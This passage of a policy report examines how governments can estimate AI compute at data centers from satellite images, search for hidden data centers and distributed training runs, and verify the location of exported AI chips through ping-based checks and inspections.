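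Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored ghost images around them, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records one color after another. Epoch AI also noticed cars parked in front of one building. The fourth building shows no signs of operation. A local government announced in September that it had passed a completion step. Epoch AI allows three months after that for installing servers, so it expects the building to open in December.

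The three running buildings have an IT power of 170 megawatts. To estimate their chips, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time and assumed four months between sale and use. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. Uncertainty about the cooling can explain part of this range, and the rest has to come from factors that can't be seen in images, such as the chip type, the power per chip and the number of empty racks.

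Changing only the assumed power per chip noticeably changes the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,500 watts of IT power for each Ascend chip. The general factor of 1.74 would give about 1,220 watts for a 910C, so the same 170 megawatts could run 140,000 chips, a quarter more than Epoch AI's count.

Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's production. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so their estimate implies that Horinger received 11% of them, which is plausible for one of its largest sites. This check could have ruled out an impossible number of chips, but half or double the estimate would also have passed.

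According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate of current IT power fell from 184 to 170 megawatts on the day the report came out, and the estimate of current compute fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. For the campus after its next expansion, Epoch AI raised the projected power from 346 to 351 megawatts but cut the projected compute from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e. These changes are small compared with the 90% interval, and a government should not read such a revision as a change in what Huawei has built.

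### Why power does not give compute

Google's Omaha site also has three buildings in operation. Its IT power is 237 megawatts, 1.4 times Horinger's, but its estimated compute is 199,000 H100e, about 2.5 times Horinger's. The table breaks both sites down by building, using the increases in Epoch AI's timelines.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
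| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Horinger 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
| Horinger 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | 490 |
| Horinger 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 480 |

Google's oldest building provides only slightly more compute per megawatt than Huawei's buildings. Most of the difference between the sites comes from Google's third building, which probably contains much newer TPUs. Huawei's efficiency hardly changed over the same period because it was still installing the 910C. Epoch AI expects Google to add two more 79-megawatt buildings by mid-2028, one with about 300,000 H100e and the other with about 400,000. Google's five buildings would then have equal power but differ in compute by up to a factor of ten.

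The estimates for Google's chips are also uncertain. An earlier version of Epoch AI's Omaha entry listed the first two buildings at 108,000 H100e. Epoch AI later reduced this to 88,000 without changing the power figure.

American sites also differ in computing per megawatt. Epoch AI lists Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e, while Abilene has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e. Ranking the two by power would therefore get their order by compute wrong. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. At those rates, computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites grows by about 40% a year, so an analyst who assumes last year's chips will considerably underestimate a new site's compute.

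The largest site in the world by both measures is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's compute. By late November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%. Even the top of Horinger's 90% interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's figure, so Huawei's site is far smaller anywhere in that interval.

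### Checking what companies announce

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026 with an analyst's study of two sites. The analyst, who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, accepts that images can't show chips but argues that they can verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity.

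The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center there. An image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so work had begun. Khazna also said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

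On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that parts of the site did not yet have foundations. The metal framework was only nearing completion in late August, and builders were still working on the roof in mid-November. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," as the study allows, but the data center cannot have opened in the third quarter. Khazna's own April update gave a later date, December 2026, for completion of the first phase, which fits the images much better.

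Checks like this could help a government that licenses chip exports. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. If a buyer there requested chips for a building that had no roof yet, officials could ask where the buyer planned to keep the chips until the building was ready.

The second site is the original Colossus in Memphis, which xAI built before becoming part of SpaceX. The study used images of this site to check permits and power figures. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph from March 2025 showed 35, which the study considers a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. Local authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

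The study also estimated Colossus's grid power. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. A third substation on the site was about the same size, so the study inferred that it would supply another 150 megawatts, which matches the utility's announcements. The cooling equipment was less informative, because Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which would have fit many figures besides the published 300.

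Heim and Pilz were right to doubt that satellite images can identify a data center's chips, since even the Horinger estimate relies on sales data for the chip type. But they were too pessimistic about measuring power. Epoch AI's checks suggest that analysts can usually estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment to within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one.

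### What the images leave open

When a data center rents out its space, analysts may not know who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power and says ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. Epoch AI assumes they are Ascend 910Cs and estimates 123,000 H100e. If the building held smuggled Nvidia B200s instead, the chip formula would give about 106,000 of them, or 265,000 H100e. The cooling equipment could look the same in both cases. Smuggled chips are common enough in China that an analyst can't dismiss this possibility, though filling the site would take a large share of all the chips smugglers are thought to have moved.

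It can be unclear which developer uses a data center, even when its owner is well known. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha data center, but marks this as speculative. Cloud companies often keep secret which developer uses which building.

Moving fans and water vapor are signs that computers are running, but they do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government that wants to know about a particular training run therefore needs other sources. A single image also cannot show a data center's average power use, which Epoch AI says is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists suggests more research on thermal images, which show heat directly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

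Before the roof goes on, a satellite image may show the floor layout, from which an analyst could estimate the number of racks. This period lasts only a few months, so the analyst has to be watching the site already or find an archived image from that period.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Until then, an analyst who looked only for large outdoor cooling units would miss some of the chips held by one of the world's biggest chip owners. A government might also want to hide a data center deliberately, which is a different problem from measuring a known one.

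### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025, when it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the compute at the known sites and the world total, which is based on chip sales, are both estimates.

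In late November the database had 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced, but it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many sites under 100 megawatts are also missing, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

Coverage of China is probably much lower than 46%. After a broad search of China's main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, the one in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu. If Wuhu is about the size of Horinger, the three have roughly 290,000 H100e between them, about a sixth of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China early in the year. Unless that count is too high, the rest must be in smaller or older data centers,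 in large ones that nobody has identified, or in storage.

Commercial analysts track more Chinese data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 1,000 data centers in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The analysts sell the detailed data to clients. The total covers data centers of all kinds, so if most of the servers are ordinary ones, China would have far less AI compute than 24 gigawatts suggests. The total still improves on earlier published estimates of China's data center capacity, which differed by a factor of 15.

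## Searching for hidden data centers

A hidden data center is one that its operator conceals or that observers have missed. Analysts need to know where a data center is before they can measure it, so they must pick a hidden one out from all the other buildings in a country.

Most missing sites are probably obscure rather than secret. Epoch AI expects that some data centers will never turn up in news reports, rumors or existing databases, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 AI supercomputers worldwide, using public data, and estimates that they made up only 10% to 20% of existing capacity.

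False alarms are another problem. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are hidden data centers, and a computer program flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts then have about 1,010 buildings to check, with about 100 false alarms for every data center. The same error rate would hardly matter to someone studying a known site.

### How detectability falls with size

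The main clue to a hidden data center in a satellite image is its cooling equipment, which analysts also use to measure known sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows, for three sizes of site, that this equipment becomes more ordinary as sites get smaller.

| Computing power | Electrical power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
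| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost half of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. It isn't proof, because 3% of several million buildings is still well over 100,000, though most of those probably have only a small unit on the roof. A data center with 100 H100e fits entirely in a 12-meter container.

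These sizes assume Nvidia H100s. A site as efficient as Huawei's at Horinger would reach 10 megawatts with 4,800 H100e, while one as efficient as Google's newest building in Omaha would need 14,000. For the same computing power, a site with Huawei chips thus uses more electricity and is easier to find than one with the latest American chips. The threshold in H100e will rise as chips become more efficient.

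Joshua Clymer tested this kind of search in 2025 with a program that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

The four misses are limited evidence, because a program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The perfect score for larger sites is also limited evidence. If the sample had included 20 of them, a program that misses one in ten would have found all 20 about 12% of the time. The test also did not include any truly hidden data centers, because somebody must already have identified every one in the sample.

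Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e depends on this one analysis and that a greater effort might find smaller sites. Cooling equipment also changes at about that size, which is a physical reason to believe the threshold is roughly right.

Other sensors don't help much with small sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of a building, and the other country can refuse overflights. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground, but someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion.

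### What deliberate concealment changes

All of these thresholds apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If an operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that observers cannot rule out a hidden data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They consider this range very uncertain, and there is little public research on concealment. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public researchers cannot.

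If its chips ran at 40% of their peak rate, a site with 10,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months, and one with 100,000 H100e could do it in 15 days. The larger site would have more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger, and could match the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra in four and a half months.

Being unable to rule out a hidden data center is not evidence that one exists. When a search finds nothing, a government should be more reassured if the search was likely to find a hidden site. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site of 50,000 H100e. If their search would find such a site 70% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to 7%. If it would find the site only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%.

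### Training spread over many sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, the best known being DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then send each other a compressed record of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and continue from the result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates that ordinary internet connections can be fast enough for this. A developer that needs 100,000 H100s could therefore split them among 20 sites of 5,000 each, an example given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, making it too small for a satellite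 search to work well.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than a single model trained continuously. Using a simulator, Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much across sites of no more than 16 H100e as it does at one site. At 10^26 operations, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The losses grow with the number of sites, so a state that wanted to avoid detection would have reason to prefer a few dozen medium-sized sites to thousands of tiny ones.

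All of this is extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/2,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the simulator's main assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear how well such training can keep up with frontier AI, but warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

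Monitoring internet traffic would probably not reveal a distributed run either. The traffic would be encrypted, and Rahman calculates that a small site could need less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides.

### Searching through electricity records

Small sites still need electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether a country could find them using data from its own power grid. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Its power use follows from a few figures:

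- Each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server, so 16 use about 16 kilowatts.
- Cooling adds about 60%, for a total of 26 kilowatts.
- An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses about as much as 20 households.

A load that large would stand out on a home's electricity meter. Many businesses use as much power, but few use it as steadily as a training site, which runs around the clock. Most businesses are busy during the day and closed at night, so their average load is only about half their peak. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six whose average load was usually above 90% of their peak.

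Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its grid with the amounts on customers' meters to work out where the missing power was going. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

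#### How many inspections a search needs

Electricity data cannot single out a small site that shares a meter with a much larger user. Inspectors would have to visit possible locations, and Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 that could contain a 16-chip site. If inspectors choose locations at random, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site is approximately:

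**visits = possible locations × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of hidden sites))**

If a run of 10^25 operations uses 13 sites, inspectors would need about 48,000 visits, or 24,000 a year over a two-year search. If a run of 10^26 operations uses 131 sites, they would need 5,300 visits, or about 2,650 a year. The larger run is easier to catch because inspectors need to find only one of its many sites.

The table gives Parshall's ranges, which depend on the memory and connections available to the hidden sites. The last column covers a harder case, in which small sites can be hidden among much larger electricity users.

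| Training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 to 15 | 21,000 to 24,000 | 37,000 to 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 124 to 298 | 1,200 to 2,800 | 5,600 to 7,400 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Searching for the larger run would therefore be feasible, but searching for the smaller one could require an agency bigger than OSHA.

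These numbers assume that inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit. If they failed to recognize half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need twice as many visits. The numbers also depend on how many sites a run needs. Rahman's simulator gives 4,706 sites of 16 chips for a run of 10^26 operations. That is at least 15 times as many as Parshall, who used a modified version of the same simulator and assumed faster connections. If Rahman's figure is right, fewer than 100 inspections a year would be enough.

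#### Why a foreign government cannot do this alone

Parshall's conclusion applies to a country that searches its own territory using meters it trusts. The United States and China could each use the method at home, but US officials cannot read Chinese meters without permission or espionage. Even if China shared the data, they would have to worry that someone had altered it. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

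The number of inspections would be an even bigger obstacle. The lowest figure in the table is about 65 times the number of inspections that New START allowed each side. That figure comes from a study of the United States, so the number for China is unknown.

The method may be more useful in countries that are willing to help. Malaysia is a major route for smuggled chips, and its national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025. If the Malaysian government suspected that someone was running diverted chips there, it could search smart meter data and tell the United States what it found.

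### Insiders and purchases

Technicians at a hidden data center know about it no matter how small the building is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes three ways to learn from such people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Interviews would normally require the other country's agreement, but an intelligence agency can recruit sources and intercept messages without it. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open sources less robust than these methods and would use them only as a supplement.

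The chance that a whistleblower reports a hidden data center depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose 100 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 63%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. Nobody outside a secret Chinese project would know which figure is closer, and its managers would presumably choose people they trusted.

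A state that distributes a run across many small data centers makes the sites harder to see from above than one large data center, but more people could reveal them. Parshall expects a 16-chip site to need about one repair visit a year, so 130 sites would occupy one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the unusual equipment.

Governments can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply this model to violations of chip export controls. Such a program might well persuade an employee of a server company in California to come forward, but an engineer on a state project in China would take a far greater risk by doing so. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective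 against private groups and of little use against states.

Purchase records have a similar weakness. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed training run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would cost $441 million. A private company in a market economy would struggle to keep a purchase of that size out of its own and its suppliers' accounts. But a state can buy through its own agencies and companies, and foreign analysts may never see the contracts.

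State buyers still leave some traces. C4ADS, for example, found restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university contracts. A state project that needs foreign chips or memory also has to deal with sellers outside the country, and other governments may be able to demand those sellers' records. There would be fewer such records if the project could get everything it needed from Chinese suppliers.

### How much could be hidden

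Estimating how many chips are unaccounted for gives an upper limit on how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership count, which leaves about 4.5 million H100e in China or with smaller owners elsewhere. They expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster.

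This ceiling may be too low for China, because it covers only chips without a known owner. A hidden Chinese site could also contain chips that Epoch AI has already assigned to China. A better ceiling is China's whole chip stock minus the chips at known sites. Subtracting the three largest known sites from ChinaTalk's count of chips inside the country leaves about 1.5 million H100e. Most of these chips are probably in data centers that nobody is hiding, and the ceiling would fall as analysts found and measured more of those data centers.

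This ceiling is only as accurate as the chip count. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100e wide, so the true ceiling could be hundreds of thousands of H100e higher or lower. The ceiling also applies to all hidden sites combined and doesn't show how many there are.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, it could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the US getting unambiguous evidence. That would be 40,000 to 560,000 H100e of today's world total of about 40 million. The estimate, quoted in a reader's comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the US carries out the group's proposed policies competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially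 uncertain.

### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for governments to focus on tracking AI chips rather than finding the buildings that house them.

- A state could probably hide many sites of 5,000 chips, and distributed training could combine them into one large system.
- Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, other computing accounted for more than 80% of data centers' power use. Inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their time and would intrude on sensitive sites, such as those that run a government's classified networks.
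- The supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, while around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and far more are smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this view. Smaller data centers are harder to find, but a system that tracks each chip from the factory works the same way whether the chip ends up with 100,000 others or with 15. If such a system covered all new chips, governments would have to search only for chips sold before it began.

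The argument is weaker for a government that has no agreement with the country it is monitoring. The United States can't track Huawei chips from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center, so it still has to search for the data centers that house them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and expect chip tracking to be more reliable. For the United States, chip tracking is most useful where American companies still sell the chips.

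## Checking where exported chips are

A government can follow an individual chip abroad only if one of its own companies sold it. The United States does not yet require such chips to report their location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

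Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its license requires it to be. The method with the most support among researchers measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The regulator needs a few "landmark" servers at known places, and chips that can prove their identity. A check then has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a random number and notes the time.
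2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in the processor and sends the answer back.
3. The server confirms that the signature came from that particular chip and notes the time again.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a query is sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler might use radio links, which are almost as fast as light in a vacuum (300,000 kilometers per second), so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 kilometers. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

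The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look nearer. That would require a signal faster than light, or an answer sent before the challenge arrived, and nobody can sign a random number before receiving it. If a computer in Malaysia forwarded the challenge to a chip in China, the trip to China and back would add to the delay. The main way around the test is to extract the key from the chip and use it to answer from Malaysia while the chip runs in China.

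The method works better in places far from China. Johor, in Malaysia, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland. If a chip answers a landmark in Johor within 13 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, even if the smuggler uses radio, and a chip in the same city as the landmark should answer well within that time. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, and the chip might take that long just to compute its signature.

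Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using Google's ordinary cloud servers as reference points.

### Inspections, declarations and other methods

A regulator could also send people to look, or ask the owner. The table compares the main options.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
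|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site and count the chips | Expensive, and the chips can leave the next day |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in selected chips | Does not show where the chip normally runs |
| Video inspection | The owner films the chips | The owner could stage or alter the film |
| Company attestation | The owner declares where the chips are | A front company will sign anything |
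| Inventory tools | The owner's software lists its chips | The owner controls the software |
| GPS | The chip picks up satellite signals | Signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake |
| Network topology | The regulator infers the location from the networks the chip uses | The owner can reroute the traffic |
| Ping | A landmark server times the chip's answer | Gives only an approximate location |

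Physical inspections have a mixed record. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites revealed that many chips were unaccounted for, but smugglers have prepared for inspections by renting data center space and, allegedly, by using dummy equipment.

An inspector who arrives without warning is harder to fool. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's March 2026 version lists only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring chips in for the day or take incriminating ones away. The criticism is fair, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules.

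US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they thought likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track the crate or the server, and smugglers who know about them can search for them. They are more useful for building a criminal case than for tracking hundreds of thousands of chips over several years.

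### The CSET study

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared these methods in September 2026, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They used four criteria:

- verifiability, or whether the regulator can confirm the result
- accuracy
- security against cheating
- repeatability.

Feldgoise told Tavenner in an October interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

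CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, would detect per dollar. Inspections did not beat pings in any scenario, so the result is unlikely to depend on one doubtful number. However, all the scenarios came from the same model, and how many there were matters less than the range of assumptions behind them.

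A simplified example shows why pings are so effective. Suppose American chips are at 500 foreign sites, ten of which have sent their chips to China. Inspectors who visit 50 randomly chosen sites a year can expect to catch one of the ten. If landmark servers ping every chip, all ten sites fail the test. If network faults cause 5% of the other 490 sites to fail too, inspectors can find all ten by visiting about 35 sites.

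CSET accordingly recommends a ping system with physical inspections to investigate the leads. It would introduce the system gradually and put one organization in charge of the records:

- At first, companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, so that the industry can develop and test several.
- After a trial period, BIS either requires the best approach or leaves the choice open.
- A single body knows where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.
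- A third party certified by BIS runs the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The single body matters because smuggled chips often pass through several companies. If each owner had to report on its own chips, the duty would eventually fall on a front company, which would lie or disappear.

#### Shortcomings

The CSET researchers think that location verification would help enforcement, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. The easiest shortcoming to measure is its limited accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes only a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fiber and back, so even small network delays reduce the accuracy. The regulator can tell whether a chip is in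 Malaysia or China, but can't tell which data center in Johor it is in.

That would be a serious problem for checking compliance with a license that names a specific building. It matters less for detecting smuggling to China, because those chips usually travel much farther than 20 miles.

A ping also cannot identify who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Johor, the GPU will pass every location check because it is where it is supposed to be. An opponent with enough resources, such as a state, may also be able to fake a chip's location by extracting the key from its processor, though a broker who mislabels shipments probably could not.

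Deterrence is the hardest effect to estimate. Smugglers would have to spend money to get around the checks, and some would presumably give up, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how many. A government that introduced pings and then saw fewer smuggling cases would also have trouble telling whether smuggling had fallen or smugglers had become better at hiding it.

### What it would cost

CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but not trivial. The think tank IAPS was more optimistic in an earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

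That figure is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. Those servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A budget of $1 million would pay for 13 of them for three years. The lower estimate is plausible only if a few landmark servers are enough or if the operator can use existing cloud servers, as in the demonstration with H100s.

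Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the trade. $12.5 million buys about 340 of Nvidia's B200s, and the Supermicro case alone involves servers worth $2.5 billion. Staff may be the larger expense, because people have to maintain the register of chips, explain false alarms and visit sites that fail a check. BIS has few staff for this kind of work.

### Nvidia's own system

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, often called neoclouds, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps customers prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. It combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

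Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 GPUs, about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The share of what Nvidia has sold by now is smaller. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, no list of the chips it applies to and no penalty for companies that refuse.

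The system also differs from the one CSET recommends because the seller runs it, and Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to report. Nvidia says the software needs signed reports that work only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. But researchers used signed answers from H100s in their demonstration, so Nvidia could perhaps extend the system to older chips if it wanted to or the law required it.

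### Objections and replies

The main proposal for compulsory checks is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

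Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account is not neutral. But the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A better objection is that no public trial has tested a ping system against people who stand to gain millions of dollars by cheating it. CSET's trial period would be one way to find out whether such a system works against them.

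#### Surveillance

Foreign customers may worry that a chip that reports its location also reports other information. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that the chips had no "kill switches" or back doors and that both would be a bad idea. Locating a chip by ping requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, says that the software would not show what models a chip trains or what data it processes, and that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power use and temperature.

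This answers the technical objection, but a customer in Jakarta still has to trust the American supplier's account of what the software does. A certified third party would help only if foreign customers trusted it more than they trust Nvidia or BIS.

#### Lost sales

If customers distrust tracked chips, some may buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose the sale and its influence over the buyer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the American foreign policy think tank CSIS, asks whether the rules would preserve trust in US technology. Supporters expect the opposite. The Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous licenses, which let smugglers get more chips. If BIS could check where chips went, it could approve more exports.

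Three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made the same argument to Congress in June 2026. They predicted faster approvals and larger sales, and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report.

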